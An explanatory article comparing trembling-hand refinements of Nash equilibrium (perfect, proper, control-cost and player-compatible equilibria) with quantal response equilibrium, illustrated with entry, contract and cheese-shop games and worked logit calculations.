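# Trembles and quantal response: two explanations of play that departs from equilibrium

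## Equilibrium, unreached moves and two ideas of error

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the outcome depends on the choices of several people or organisations. Its central concept, the Nash equilibrium, describes players who make no mistakes. Real players often make mistakes, and game theorists have two main ways of modelling them. In one, a player occasionally picks an action by accident, called a tremble, with a probability that need not depend on how much the player loses by it. In the other, known as quantal response, a player chooses better actions more often than worse ones, so mistakes are rarer when the player loses more by them. The two models can give different predictions for the same game, especially at moves that nobody makes in equilibrium.

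### Games, strategies and an empty threat

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers that represent how much each player values each outcome. When the outcome is uncertain, players compare expected payoffs. An expected payoff is the sum of each possible outcome's payoff multiplied by its probability.

A small example from the textbook chapter *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) illustrates most of the other vocabulary. A firm, the entrant, decides whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the entrant comes in, the incumbent can collude, which keeps the price high and splits the market, or fight by cutting the price drastically. In each cell below, the entrant's payoff comes first and the incumbent's second.

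| | Incumbent colludes if entry occurs | Incumbent fights if entry occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant enters | 40, 50 | −10, 0 |
| Entrant stays out | 0, 300 | 0, 300 |

A game tree shows the order of the moves, which the table leaves out. Each decision point is a node, each action is a branch leading from that node, and the payoffs are at the ends of the final branches. Here the entrant's node comes first, and the incumbent's node is at the end of the "enter" branch.

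A strategy is a plan that specifies an action for every decision point the player might face, including those that play may never reach. So the incumbent's strategy includes a response to entry even if the entrant stays out. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to such plans. These probabilities can represent deliberate randomising or the other players' uncertainty about what this player will do.

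A best response is an action with the highest expected payoff, given what the other players do. Suppose the incumbent would fight with probability f. Entering then gives the entrant an expected payoff of 40(1 − f) − 10f = 40 − 50f, and staying out gives 0. Entry is the best response when f is below 0.8.

In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the strategies of the others. John Nash introduced the concept in his 1950 doctoral thesis and, as van Damme (2014) recounts in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave two justifications for it. The first is that if a theory of rational play singles out one solution and the players know it, they will conform to it only if it is an equilibrium. The second is that if people drawn from large populations play a game repeatedly, learn from experience which of their strategies do well, and eventually settle down, they settle on an equilibrium.

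The entry game has two Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises. In one, the entrant enters and the incumbent colludes. In the other, the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight. In this second equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own plan. The entrant would lose 10 by entering, and the incumbent gets 300 whatever it plans, as long as the entrant stays out. The equilibrium is still hard to believe in, because the threat to fight is empty. Once the entrant is in the market, the incumbent gets 50 by colluding and 0 by fighting, so it will collude.

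In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten, who later shared a Nobel prize with Nash, found a way to exclude such equilibria. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single decision point and forms a game of its own. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The incumbent's decision after entry is a subgame with one player, and fighting is not a best response there, so only the equilibrium with entry and collusion survives. Selten applied the idea to this problem. Gul (1997) explains in *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists* that earlier work on entry had assumed that incumbents kept prices low to deter competitors, without asking why a competitor should expect the price to stay low after it had entered.

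### Why equilibrium leaves unreached moves open

A move or decision point is off the equilibrium path if play never reaches it when everyone follows the equilibrium. In the equilibrium with the empty threat, the incumbent's whole decision is off the path, so Nash's definition allows the incumbent to plan a move that would be foolish to carry out. Suppose the entrant enters with probability ε. A plan to collude gives the incumbent 50ε + 300(1 − ε), and a plan to fight gives 300(1 − ε), which is 50ε less. When ε is zero, the two payoffs are equal and every plan is a best response. Yet the incumbent's plan for this unreached decision determines whether the entrant enters.

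Experience does not help either. In a population where entrants always stay out, incumbents never learn that fighting forfeits 50, and entrants never learn that the threat was empty. Nash's justification from learning therefore applies only to what players observe.

Subgame perfection solves this problem when every player knows everything that has happened so far, but it does much less when players lack information. *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) changes the entry game so that the entrant is weak or strong with equal probability, and only the entrant knows which. The incumbent still gets 50 from colluding, but fighting gives it 60 against a weak entrant and 0 against a strong one. After entry, the incumbent's two possible nodes form an information set, a group of decision points that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. No subgame starts at either node,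 so subgame perfection adds no restriction there beyond Nash equilibrium.

What the incumbent should do now depends on its belief. Let p be the probability it attaches to facing a strong entrant. Fighting has an expected payoff of 60(1 − p), which beats 50 only if p is below one sixth. The usual source of such a belief is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

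P(strong | entry) = P(entry | strong) × P(strong) / P(entry)

If both types of entrant stay out in equilibrium, the formula's numerator and denominator are both zero, so it has no value and any belief is compatible with it. Rasmusen shows that whether the equilibrium holds can depend on which belief the incumbent is given. If the belief is p = 0.1, fighting is worth 54, so the incumbent fights, both types stay out, and the equilibrium holds. If the belief stays at the original even odds, fighting is worth 30, so the incumbent colludes, both types want to enter, and the equilibrium fails.

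Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, responded by making beliefs an explicit part of the solution. The analyst has to specify them at every information set, including those off the path, but the approach does not explain where those beliefs should come from. Milchtaich (2023), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, objects that beliefs off the path may be largely arbitrary. People often defend an equilibrium as a self-enforcing convention, but a belief about an event that never occurs can be neither self-enforcing nor a convention.

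If players sometimes make mistakes, what to believe after an unexpected move depends on which mistakes they make and how often. Suppose weak firms enter by mistake with probability a and strong firms with probability b. Entry now has a positive probability, so Bayes' rule applies, and because the two types are equally common, the probability that an entrant is strong is p = b/(a + b). Only the ratio of the two error rates matters, so dividing both by a million leaves the belief unchanged. The belief of 0.1 that sustained the threat assumes that weak firms enter by mistake nine times as often as strong ones, and Rasmusen sees no justification for this. If both types make the mistake equally often, p is one half and the threat fails.

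### Trembles and stochastic choice

Selten introduced errors to solve a theoretical problem. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) conceded that his earlier definition had not removed all the difficulties about unreached parts of a game, and he renamed it "subgame perfect" to free the word "perfect" for a stricter one. The new definition gives every player a small, independent chance of a mistake at every information set. Such a mistake, or tremble, is an unintended action whose probability is set outside the model. With trembles, every decision point is reached with positive probability, so planning a foolish action there lowers a player's expected payoff. In the original entry game the expected loss is the 50ε calculated above, which is positive for any ε above zero, so the definition rules out the threat to fight. A trembling-hand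 perfect equilibrium is, roughly, one that play approaches as the probability of trembles shrinks to zero.

Selten's trembles are a device for reasoning about moves that do not happen, and the predicted play contains no mistakes. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, find it ironic that such sophisticated concepts of rationality depend on players who do not always maximise. Trembles can still reasonably be read as treating perfect rationality as the limiting case of slightly imperfect rationality. According to Gul, one of Selten's lasting ideas is that a sensible definition of rationality has to take some account of other players' possible lapses. The practical weakness, seen in the ratio b/(a + b), is that the answer can depend on which trembles the analyst assumes, and the definition gives little help in choosing them.

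The other idea began in psychology, with experiments in which people made real mistakes. L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that the same stimulus produces different impressions at different times, so a person comparing two similar stimuli will sometimes rank them wrongly. R. Duncan Luce published an influential theory of probabilistic choice in 1959. In the typical experiment, a subject judges which of two lights is brighter. Subjects seldom get it wrong when one light is much brighter, but their chance of answering correctly falls toward one half as the difference shrinks to zero. Replacing brightness with payoffs gives a quantal response, a choice rule that assigns every action a positive probability and gives higher probabilities to actions with higher expected payoffs.

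Economists used such rules for individual decisions long before they used them for games. Nash equilibrium excludes them because a player in equilibrium never chooses an inferior action, however small the difference in payoff. In 1981 Robert Rosenthal argued that players in games where everyone sees every move should assign subjective probabilities to all later choices and then decide as they would in a one-person problem. By 1989 he had a model in which the probability of an action increases linearly with its expected payoff.

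McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the general version in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995). In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each player makes a quantal response to correct beliefs about the others' error-prone choice probabilities. Researchers most often use the logit rule, in which choice probabilities are proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff) and the precision λ measures how sensitive players are to payoffs. Selten's vanishing trembles were never meant for fitting data, but McKelvey and Palfrey fitted their model to data from a variety of experiments. They extended it to sequential games in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), with a separate quantal response at each decision point. This version is called agent quantal response equilibrium (AQRE).

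### Three questions about errors

Models of error in games differ on three points.

Uniform trembles and quantal responses differ in whether the chance of an error depends on the expected payoff a player loses by not choosing the best response. In the original entry game, the incumbent loses 50 by fighting after entry. If collusion were worth only 1 to the incumbent, it would lose only 1 by fighting. A uniform tremble, which falls on every available action with equal probability, would produce exactly as many price wars as before, while a quantal response would produce more. Experiments give some reason to care about this difference, since van Damme lists among the regular findings that people play strategies that are not best responses and may ignore small payoff differences altogether.

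Players may or may not anticipate each other's errors, meaning that they allow for them when choosing their own actions. If they do, even a small error rate can change behaviour a lot, because a player may sensibly avoid an otherwise good option that would be disastrous if someone else made an error.

Vanishingly rare errors help to select an equilibrium but are not part of the final prediction. Sizeable errors are part of it, so a researcher can compare their predicted frequency with data.

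The answers can lead to very different conclusions in a variant of the entry game. In this variant, a price war ruins the entrant, whose payoff is −400 instead of −10, and everything else is unchanged. Suppose incumbents fight after 10 percent of entries, even though they do better by colluding. The entrant's expected payoff from entering is then 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 400 = −4, slightly less than its payoff from staying out.

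The noisy Nash model is a benchmark in which players follow the Nash equilibrium with a fixed probability and otherwise choose at random, without allowing for each other's errors. If players choose at random 20 percent of the time, incumbents fight after 10 percent of entries. Entrants ignore this and follow the equilibrium with entry and collusion, so 90 percent of them enter. If entrants instead anticipate these random errors, staying out becomes their best response, and only the 10 percent who err enter. Under the logit rule, with a separate response at each decision point and λ set at about 0.044 so that incumbents again fight after 10 percent of entries, about 46 percent of entrants enter. They also anticipate the fighting, but entering lowers their expected payoff by only 4 points, so they often enter by mistake.

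| Model | Does the chance of an error depend on its cost? | Do other players anticipate errors? | How large are errors? | Entry in the variant game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trembling-hand perfection | Not necessarily | Yes | Vanishingly rare | 100% |
| Equilibrium with uniform trembles | No | Yes | Any size; 20% random choice here | 10% |
| Noisy Nash model | No | No | Sizeable; 20% random choice here | 90% |
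| QRE (here in its sequential form, AQRE) | Yes | Yes | Sizeable; λ sets the size | 46% |

The entry in the first row is "not necessarily" because Selten's definition allows trembles that lose a player more to be either rarer or more common than those that lose less, as long as all of them vanish in the limit. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium of 1978 requires mistakes with larger payoff losses to be much less frequent, but every mistake still vanishes. Error rates therefore depend on payoff losses in proper equilibrium as well as in quantal response. QRE differs in that the errors remain in the prediction, where they can change what the other players do.

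## Trembles: rare errors and the equilibria that survive them

Selten's 1975 definition uses a perturbed game, which has the same players, actions and payoffs as the original but gives every action a of player i a small positive minimum probability η(a). These minimum probabilities are called trembles. A player who wants to choose one action for certain can only come close, because every other action keeps its minimum probability.

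In an equilibrium of the perturbed game, players give every action that is not a best response exactly its minimum:

u(a) < u(a′) implies p(a) = η(a)

Here u(a) is the expected payoff of action a against the others' actual, trembling play, and p(a) is the probability of choosing it. A combination of strategies is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium of the original game if some sequence of perturbed games, with all the minimum probabilities shrinking to zero, has equilibria that approach it. Selten proved that every finite game has at least one trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

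*Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (van Damme 1991) gives an equivalent description of a tremble. Player i intends to play s, but with probability ε makes a mistake and instead plays an action drawn from a fixed distribution σ. Actual play is (1 − ε)s + εσ. The analyst chooses both ε and σ. Selten had no theory of how often mistakes happen or which mistakes they are. He attributed errors to "momentary insanity" and left the psychological mechanism unspecified, except that it gives every action positive probability.

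Trembles are uniform when every action has the same minimum probability. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) uses uniform trembles in its perturbed game, but Selten's definition allows any positive minimums, and much of what follows depends on letting them differ between actions.

### An equilibrium that no tremble supports

Suppose two firms each receive a contract that benefits both of them, but only if both sign.

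| | Firm 2 signs | Firm 2 ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 signs | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Firm 1 ignores it | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

There are two Nash equilibria, one in which both firms sign and one in which both ignore the contract. The second is an equilibrium because neither firm gains by signing alone. It is strange, though, because ignoring the contract is weakly dominated, which means that signing is never worse and is sometimes better.

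In the perturbed game, firm 2 signs with probability at least η, even if only by accident. Signing is then worth at least η to firm 1, and ignoring the contract is worth 0. Firm 1 therefore signs as often as the rules allow, and firm 2 does the same for the same reason. This is true however small η is and whatever the other minimums are. As the trembles vanish, play approaches the equilibrium in which both sign, and no sequence of trembles leads to the other equilibrium.

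In the lecture notes *Computational Game Theory*, Dán (2025) states that a Nash equilibrium of a finite two-player game is perfect exactly when neither player's strategy is weakly dominated. With three or more players, a perfect equilibrium still contains no weakly dominated strategies, but some Nash equilibria without them are not perfect.

### Slips in plans and slips in moves

The firms make one decision each. When a player moves more than once, the analyst has to decide whether a tremble is a slip in choosing a complete plan for the game or a separate slip at each information set. Selten's definition for sequential games uses separate slips. It gives each information set its own agent, who has the player's payoffs but no control over the player's other agents.

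The difference matters in one of van Damme's examples. Player 1 can stop at once, which gives each player a payoff of 2, or continue. Player 2 can then stop, which gives each a payoff of 1, or continue. If player 2 continues, player 1 moves again and makes either a good choice, which gives each a payoff of 3, or a bad one, which gives each 0. The table lists player 1's complete plans.

| | Player 2 stops | Player 2 continues |
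|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 continues, then chooses badly | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 continues, then chooses well | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

In the equilibrium where both would stop, player 2 moves only if player 1 has continued by mistake. Let b be the probability of a tremble to the bad plan and g the probability of a tremble to the good one. Stopping is worth b + g to player 2, and continuing is worth 3g, so stopping is a best response if b is at least 2g. The definition allows this when trembles fall on whole plans, so the equilibrium is perfect in this sense, although it is not even subgame perfect.

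With a separate tremble at each move, the same equilibrium fails. Even if player 1 continued by accident, player 1 will choose correctly at the next move, barring another unlikely tremble. Continuing is therefore worth nearly 3 to player 2, so player 2 continues. Player 1 expects this and continues deliberately.

That argument relies on player 1's slips being independent, so that player 2 still trusts player 1's next move almost completely after seeing an unexpected one. Van Damme shows that the argument can fail if there is even a small chance that player 1 has unusual payoffs. Suppose this unusual player 1 gets 4 whenever player 2 stops or player 1 makes the bad choice. Such a player continues and would then make the bad choice. If an ordinary player 1 stops at once, player 2 takes any decision to continue as evidence of the unusual payoffs, and so stops. Stopping at once is then best for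 the ordinary player 1, so there is again an equilibrium in which both stop, however small the chance of unusual payoffs.

Separate slips at each decision can rule out a plan that would be optimal without them. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives an example with a single player, who can take 1 immediately or go on to a second decision between 1 and 0. If the player slips at the second decision with probability q, going on has an expected payoff of 1 − q, so taking 1 immediately is strictly better for every positive q. If trembles instead fall on whole plans, going on and then taking 1 is worth as much as taking 1 immediately, and both plans survive.

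This caution about one's own mistakes can even justify a weakly dominated plan. In another of van Damme's examples, player 1 either does a simple task or hands it to player 2, and both get 1 if whoever has the task does it correctly. Planning to do the task correctly oneself is never worse than handing it over, and is better if player 2 makes a mistake. With separate trembles, however, player 1 may hand it over for fear of being the more likely to make a mistake. In van Damme's remedy, quasi-perfect equilibrium, players allow for everyone else's future mistakes but not their own.

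Neither reading of a tremble is therefore stricter in general. Selten's choice seems the natural one for errors like pressing the wrong key, which is a slip in a move. But under it, players must also allow for mistakes in their own later decisions, even when their chance of error is vanishingly small.

### One sequence of trembles is enough

The equilibrium in which both players stop survived because the analyst could choose b and g to support it. This freedom is a general feature of perfection. As van Damme points out, an equilibrium is perfect if a single sequence of trembles supports it, even if almost every other sequence would rule it out.

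If an equilibrium had to survive every sequence of trembles, some games would have no solution. Suppose a guard watches either the front or the back door of a building. A passer-by gets 1 by walking on and 0 by breaking in at either door. The guard gets 1 unless a break-in happens at the unwatched door. In equilibrium the passer-by walks on, and the guard is indifferent between the doors. But if accidental break-ins are more likely at one door, the guard must watch that door. No strategy for the guard survives every sequence, because some sequences make break-ins more likely at the front and others at the back.

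Perfection requires an equilibrium to survive only some sequence of trembles, and Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, showed that this admits too many equilibria. His example amounts to adding a third action, which we can call suing the other firm, to the contract game.

| | Firm 2 signs | Firm 2 ignores it | Firm 2 sues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 signs | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
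| Firm 1 ignores it | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
| Firm 1 sues | −9, −9 | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

Suing is never better for a firm than ignoring the contract, and it is equally good only when the other firm also sues. Yet having the option to sue makes the equilibrium in which both firms ignore the contract perfect.

To see why, suppose firm 2 intends to ignore the contract but signs by accident with probability a and sues by accident with probability c. Firm 1 expects a − 9c from signing and −7c from ignoring the contract. The difference is

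(a − 9c) − (−7c) = a − 2c

Ignoring the contract is a best response whenever a is at most 2c. Uniform trembles meet this condition because they make a and c equal. With both at 1 percent, signing the contract is worth −0.08 and ignoring it is worth −0.07.

At those same trembles, a firm that signs by accident loses 0.01, while a firm that sues by accident loses 6.95, nearly 700 times as much. Yet the equilibrium survives only if firms sue by accident at least half as often as they sign by accident. If accidental lawsuits were a tenth as common as accidental signatures, a − 2c would be positive, both firms would want to sign, and the equilibrium would not survive.

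This result does not depend on the tie between suing and ignoring the contract. If both firms got −8 when both sued, suing would be strictly worse than ignoring the contract in every case, but the comparison between signing and ignoring would not change. An action that no sensible player would choose can thus determine which equilibria are perfect, because players fear that someone will choose it by accident.

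The game has a third Nash equilibrium, in which both firms sue. It is not perfect, because suing is weakly dominated.

### Proper equilibrium

Myerson's solution was to restrict the trembles. Take a small number ε. Strategies are ε-proper if every action has positive probability and, for any two actions of the same player,

u(a) < u(a′) implies p(a) ≤ ε × p(a′)

In ε-proper strategies, a player chooses a worse action with at most ε times the probability of a better one, even when both are mistakes. If ε is 0.01 and three actions are strictly ranked, the second-best has a probability of at most about 1 percent and the worst at most about 0.01 percent. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper strategies as ε goes to zero. Myerson proved that every finite game written as a payoff table has a proper equilibrium, and that every proper equilibrium is perfect.

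In the contract game, suppose that both firms nearly always ignore the contract. A firm loses about 7 by suing accidentally and almost nothing by signing accidentally, so the condition requires c ≤ εa. Then a − 2c is at least a(1 − 2ε), which is positive when ε is below one half, so signing is better than ignoring the contract. The condition then makes ignoring it the rare action, which contradicts the assumption. Only the equilibrium in which both firms sign is proper.

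In the example with the good and bad plans, the condition also eliminates the equilibrium in which both players stop, even though the trembles still fall on whole plans. Player 2 always has some chance of continuing, so planning to choose badly is worse than planning to choose well. The bad plan must then be much rarer than the good one, so player 2 continues. Van Damme reports more generally that a proper equilibrium of a payoff table leads to the outcome of some sequential equilibrium in every game tree with that table.

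Proper equilibrium uses only the ranking of errors by payoff, not the size of the differences between them. In the guard's game, breaking in has the same payoff for the passer-by at either door, so the condition doesn't restrict which error is more likely, and the guard may watch either door. If the payoff of breaking in at the back falls from 0 to −0.001, perhaps because the walk is longer, break-ins there must become vanishingly rare relative to those at the front, and the guard has to watch the front with certainty. A difference of 1,000 would have the same effect, which makes it hard to believe that anyone's errors work like this.

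Another criticism is that Myerson assumed, without justification, that severe mistakes are much rarer than innocuous ones. Kleppe, Borm and Hendrikx (2012) raise this objection in *A strategic foundation for proper equilibrium* and try to derive the pattern from the players' own strategic choices.

### Paying to avoid mistakes

An older answer to the same complaint is that care takes effort. Selten raised the idea, and van Damme developed it in the 1980s as games with control costs. Players can reduce their chance of error by making more effort, but eliminating it would take infinite effort. A sensible player therefore takes the most care where a mistake would do the most harm.

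In a simple version, the player chooses the probability p of every action, gets the expected payoff from the game, and pays a control cost of −δ ln p for each action. The cost rises without limit as any p approaches zero, and δ sets how much effort matters relative to the payoffs. The best choice makes u(a) + δ/p(a) equal for all actions. It follows that, when δ is small, the probability of an error is approximately

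δ / (cost of the error)

An error that lowers a player's payoff by 7 is about one seventh as common as one that lowers it by 1, however small δ becomes. The sizes of payoff differences matter here, unlike in proper equilibrium.

These costs are enough to eliminate the bad equilibrium of the contract game. If both firms ignored the contract, each would sue by accident with probability about δ/7. Signing by accident would then cost a firm at most 2δ/7, too little for it to pay to prevent the mistake. Signing would become common, so the other firm would want to sign as well.

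The result depends on what exactly players can control. In the version that van Damme and Weibull (2000) present in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, a player chooses an intended strategy and an overall probability of error, ε. The analyst still fixes the distribution of errors, given that one occurs. The player's payoff is the payoff from the game minus δv(ε), where v is the disutility of holding the error rate down to ε. At the best choice, the marginal disutility of reducing errors further equals the expected loss from an error, l, divided by δ. With v(ε) = ε − ln ε, one of their examples, this gives

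ε = δ / (δ + l)

Players in this model make fewer errors when errors reduce their payoffs more on average, but they cannot make the worst errors less likely than others. If errors in the contract game are spread evenly over the three actions, accidental signing and accidental suing are equally likely, so the equilibrium in which both firms ignore the contract survives after all. Myerson's example depends entirely on which errors players make, and this model lets them change only how often they make errors.

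Van Damme and Weibull also found that a strategy that trembling-hand perfection excludes can survive under control costs. Suppose player 2 gets 2 from playing left and 0 from playing right. Player 1 always gets 2 from playing top, but gets 2 from bottom only if player 2 plays left, and 0 otherwise. Bottom is weakly dominated, so perfection requires top.

Suppose an error is equally likely to lead to either action. Player 2 then loses an average of 1 per error, so player 2's error rate is about δ, and half of those errors lead to right. Player 1 therefore loses about 2 × δ/2 = δ by playing bottom. Player 1's errors lead to bottom half the time, so the average loss per error is δ/2. Player 1's error rate is δ/(δ + δ/2), or two thirds, so player 1 plays bottom a third of the time, even in the limit as δ goes to zero. (The paper prints a quarter, but its own formulas give a third.) The loss from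 carelessness shrinks as fast as the effort of being careful, so it never becomes worthwhile for player 1 to be careful.

Van Damme and Weibull show that, under mild conditions on v, all error probabilities go to zero at the same rate. Their model therefore supports Myerson's view that errors that cause larger losses are rarer, but not his assumption that they are rarer by an order of magnitude. The probability of a tremble can thus depend on the loss it causes, and with control costs it varies even with the size of that loss.

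Control costs bring trembles close to quantal response, and the connection is partly mathematical. *Control costs and potential for spatial games* (2002) applies van Damme and Weibull's method to players on a network and derives choice rules that resemble logit. Control costs don't have to vanish. *Strategic Mistakes* (Flynn and Sastry, 2021) keeps them positive in a model with a very large number of players, and uses it to study how imperfect choices affect financial speculation, price-setting and the business cycle.

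### Comparing one player's trembles with another's

Proper equilibrium ranks each player's errors separately. It does not specify whether Ann is more likely than Ben to make a particular mistake, even though sometimes only that comparison matters.

Suppose a shop decides whether to stock an imported cheese while two customers, Ann and Ben, decide whether to make a special trip for it. A wasted trip costs either of them 1. If the shop has the cheese, the trip is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben. With the cheese in stock, the shop gains 2 if Ann comes and loses 1 if Ben comes, because he is a difficult customer. Without the cheese, the shop gets 0.

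In one equilibrium the shop does not stock the cheese and nobody makes the trip. If Ann's tremble, the probability that she turns up by accident, is more than half as large as Ben's, the shop does better to stock the cheese. Perfection lets the analyst assume that Ben's tremble is a hundred times as large as Ann's, so the equilibrium survives. Properness does not rule it out either, because each customer has only one possible mistake.

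The economists Drew Fudenberg and Kevin He designed player-compatible equilibrium for cases like this. They think of a tremble as an experiment by someone who is unsure how other people behave, so someone with more to gain from an action should try it at least as often. Suppose Ann's action would be strictly the best for her whenever Ben's would be at least as good as his alternatives, given the same behaviour by everybody else. Their equilibrium then requires Ann to be at least as likely to tremble to her action as Ben is to his.

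Ben's trip is worthwhile only if the shop stocks the cheese with probability at least one half. At one half, Ann expects a gain of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 from making the trip. Ann must therefore tremble towards the trip at least as often as Ben does. Given these trembles, the shop prefers to stock the cheese, so the equilibrium with empty shelves fails.

The condition depends on when an action would be worthwhile, not on how much payoff a player loses by taking it in the equilibrium being examined. In that equilibrium, a trip lowers each customer's payoff by exactly 1, so a rule based on the size of the loss could not distinguish between them. The condition can, but it requires a stronger assumption about what trembles are. The argument is persuasive when people deviate to experiment, but much less so when they deviate by accident.

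*Extended Proper Equilibrium*, an article in the Journal of Economic Theory, compares trembles across players in a way that stays closer to Myerson's proper equilibrium. All players regard any tremble that leaves the trembling player's equilibrium payoff unchanged as more likely than any tremble that lowers it, even when different players make them. The concept coincides with proper equilibrium in two-player games and adds restrictions only in games with three or more players.

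### How hard these equilibria are to compute

Finding a refined equilibrium is usually no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, which is already hard in general, even though the definitions of refined equilibria involve infinite sequences of perturbed games. Computer scientists have long known this for proper equilibrium in games written as payoff tables, but the problem remained open for game trees for almost two decades.

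The obstacle is that Myerson's condition ranks all of a player's complete plans, and a player who faces thirty separate yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion of them. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, found a way to avoid ranking every plan. In this simple case, it is enough to rank the thirty decisions by how much the player loses by getting each one wrong, and to give the errors the probabilities ε, ε², ε³ and so on, starting with the smallest loss. They prove that some set of probabilities for complete plans then satisfies a version of Myerson's condition and produces exactly these error rates, so the algorithm never has to list the plans. They also extend the idea to all game trees and show that computing a proper equilibrium has the same complexity as computing a Nash equilibrium.

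This does not hold in polytope games, where linear inequalities describe each player's possible strategies. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding a proper equilibrium in these games is NP-hard, even with two players, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. They say this is the first natural class of games in which a refinement is harder to compute than a Nash equilibrium.

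Anagnostides and colleagues studied potential games, in which a single function gives what any player gains or loses by switching actions. A standard example is a traffic game, where drivers choose routes and delay each other. In potential games, finding a perfect or proper equilibrium without randomisation is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium without it. Checking whether a combination of actions is a perfect equilibrium can be harder than finding one. When three players share identical payoffs and the full payoff table is available, an algorithm can quickly find a perfect equilibrium by looking for the highest payoff in the perturbed game. But deciding whether a given combination of actions is perfect is NP-hard, because the checker has to establish whether any sequence of trembles would support it.

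Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that solving a game with one very small tremble may not approximate the limit well. Even in three-player potential games, the tremble may have to be doubly exponentially small, on the order of 1/2^(2ⁿ), before the solution is certain to lie near a perfect equilibrium.

Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, are much easier. Fast algorithms for proper equilibrium with trembles on whole plans have existed since 2008. Ganzfried now supplies one for trembles at each information set, and credits ChatGPT with a substantial role in developing the theorem and its proof. The algorithm has to handle decision points whose probability of being reached shrinks to zero. In the one-player example above, the probability of going on is ε/(1 + ε), and the probability of going on and then taking the 1 is ε/(1 + ε)². Both approach zero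 as ε does, so their separate limits don't determine what the player would do at the second decision. Their ratio, 1/(1 + ε), approaches 1, so a player who reached that decision would take the 1. Ganzfried therefore computes the ratios before taking the limit.

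## Quantal response: errors that are rarer when they cost more

In models with control costs, players make an error less often the more it lowers their payoff, but theorists developed this idea mainly to study what happens as errors vanish. In quantal response models, errors persist, and they arise because players compare expected payoffs imperfectly.

### From noisy payoffs to the logit rule

Suppose action a has expected payoff u(a), but the player acts on a noisy version of it, u(a) + ε(a)/λ. The term ε(a) is random and varies from action to action, and the precision λ determines how little it matters. The player chooses the action with the highest noisy payoff. With two actions, a and b, that means choosing a whenever ε(b) − ε(a) is less than λ[u(a) − u(b)]. The probability of choosing a is therefore

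P(a) = F(λ[u(a) − u(b)])

where F(z) is the probability that ε(b) − ε(a) is less than z. If the two noise terms are independent and have the same distribution, neither is more likely to be the larger, so F(0) is one half. Two equally good actions are then equally likely, and the better of two unequal actions is always the more likely one. The exact shape of F depends on the noise. If the difference between the noise terms is uniformly distributed, the probability rises in a straight line with the payoff difference, as in Rosenthal's 1989 model. Normally distributed noise gives the probit rule.

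The logit rule comes from noise with an extreme-value distribution, for which the probability that ε is below z is exp(−e^(−z)). Suppose the noise for action a is z. Then a has the highest noisy payoff if the noise for every other action b is below z + λ[u(a) − u(b)]. Multiplying the probabilities of these events together, weighting by the density of z and integrating, with s = e^(−z), gives

P(a) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−s Σ_b exp(λ[u(b) − u(a)])) ds = exp(λu(a)) / Σ_b exp(λu(b))

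The odds between any two actions therefore depend only on the difference between their payoffs:

P(a) / P(b) = exp(λ[u(a) − u(b)])

As the payoff loss from an error grows, the error becomes rarer much faster under logit than under the control costs described earlier. With those control costs, an error that lowers the payoff by 7 is about a seventh as common as one that lowers it by 1. Under logit with λ = 1, it is about one four-hundredth as common.

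The logit rule also has a control-cost interpretation. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, note that it follows if players get some utility from randomising itself, in proportion to the entropy of their choices, a standard measure of randomness. Such a player maximises

Σ P(a)u(a) − (1/λ) Σ P(a) ln P(a)

and the solution is the logit formula. So the same choice probabilities can come from noisy payoffs or from a deliberate trade-off between payoff and the effort of being precise.

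### The equilibrium as a fixed point

In a game, each player's expected payoffs depend on the other players' choice probabilities. Any set of choice probabilities therefore determines everyone's expected payoffs, and the logit rule turns those payoffs into a new set of choice probabilities. A QRE is a set that this calculation leaves unchanged, or a fixed point. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that one always exists using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which applies because the new probabilities change continuously with the old ones.

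The following game has only one Nash equilibrium, and both players randomise in it. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let x be the probability of Up and y the probability of Left. Row expects 9y from Up and 1 − y from Down, and is indifferent when y is 0.1. Column expects 1 − x from Left and x from Right, and is indifferent when x is 0.5. In the Nash equilibrium, then, Row plays Up half the time and Column plays Left a tenth of the time. The logit equilibrium has to satisfy both of these equations at once:

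x = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(10y − 1)))

y = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(2x − 1)))

The solution has no simple formula, but repeated calculation finds it for λ = 1. If Column plays Left half the time, Up is worth 4.5 to Row and Down 0.5, so Row plays Up with probability 0.98. Column then plays Left with probability 0.28. This makes Up less attractive, so Row's probability falls to 0.85, and Column's rises to 0.33. The corrections get smaller, and the probabilities settle at x = 0.894 and y = 0.313.

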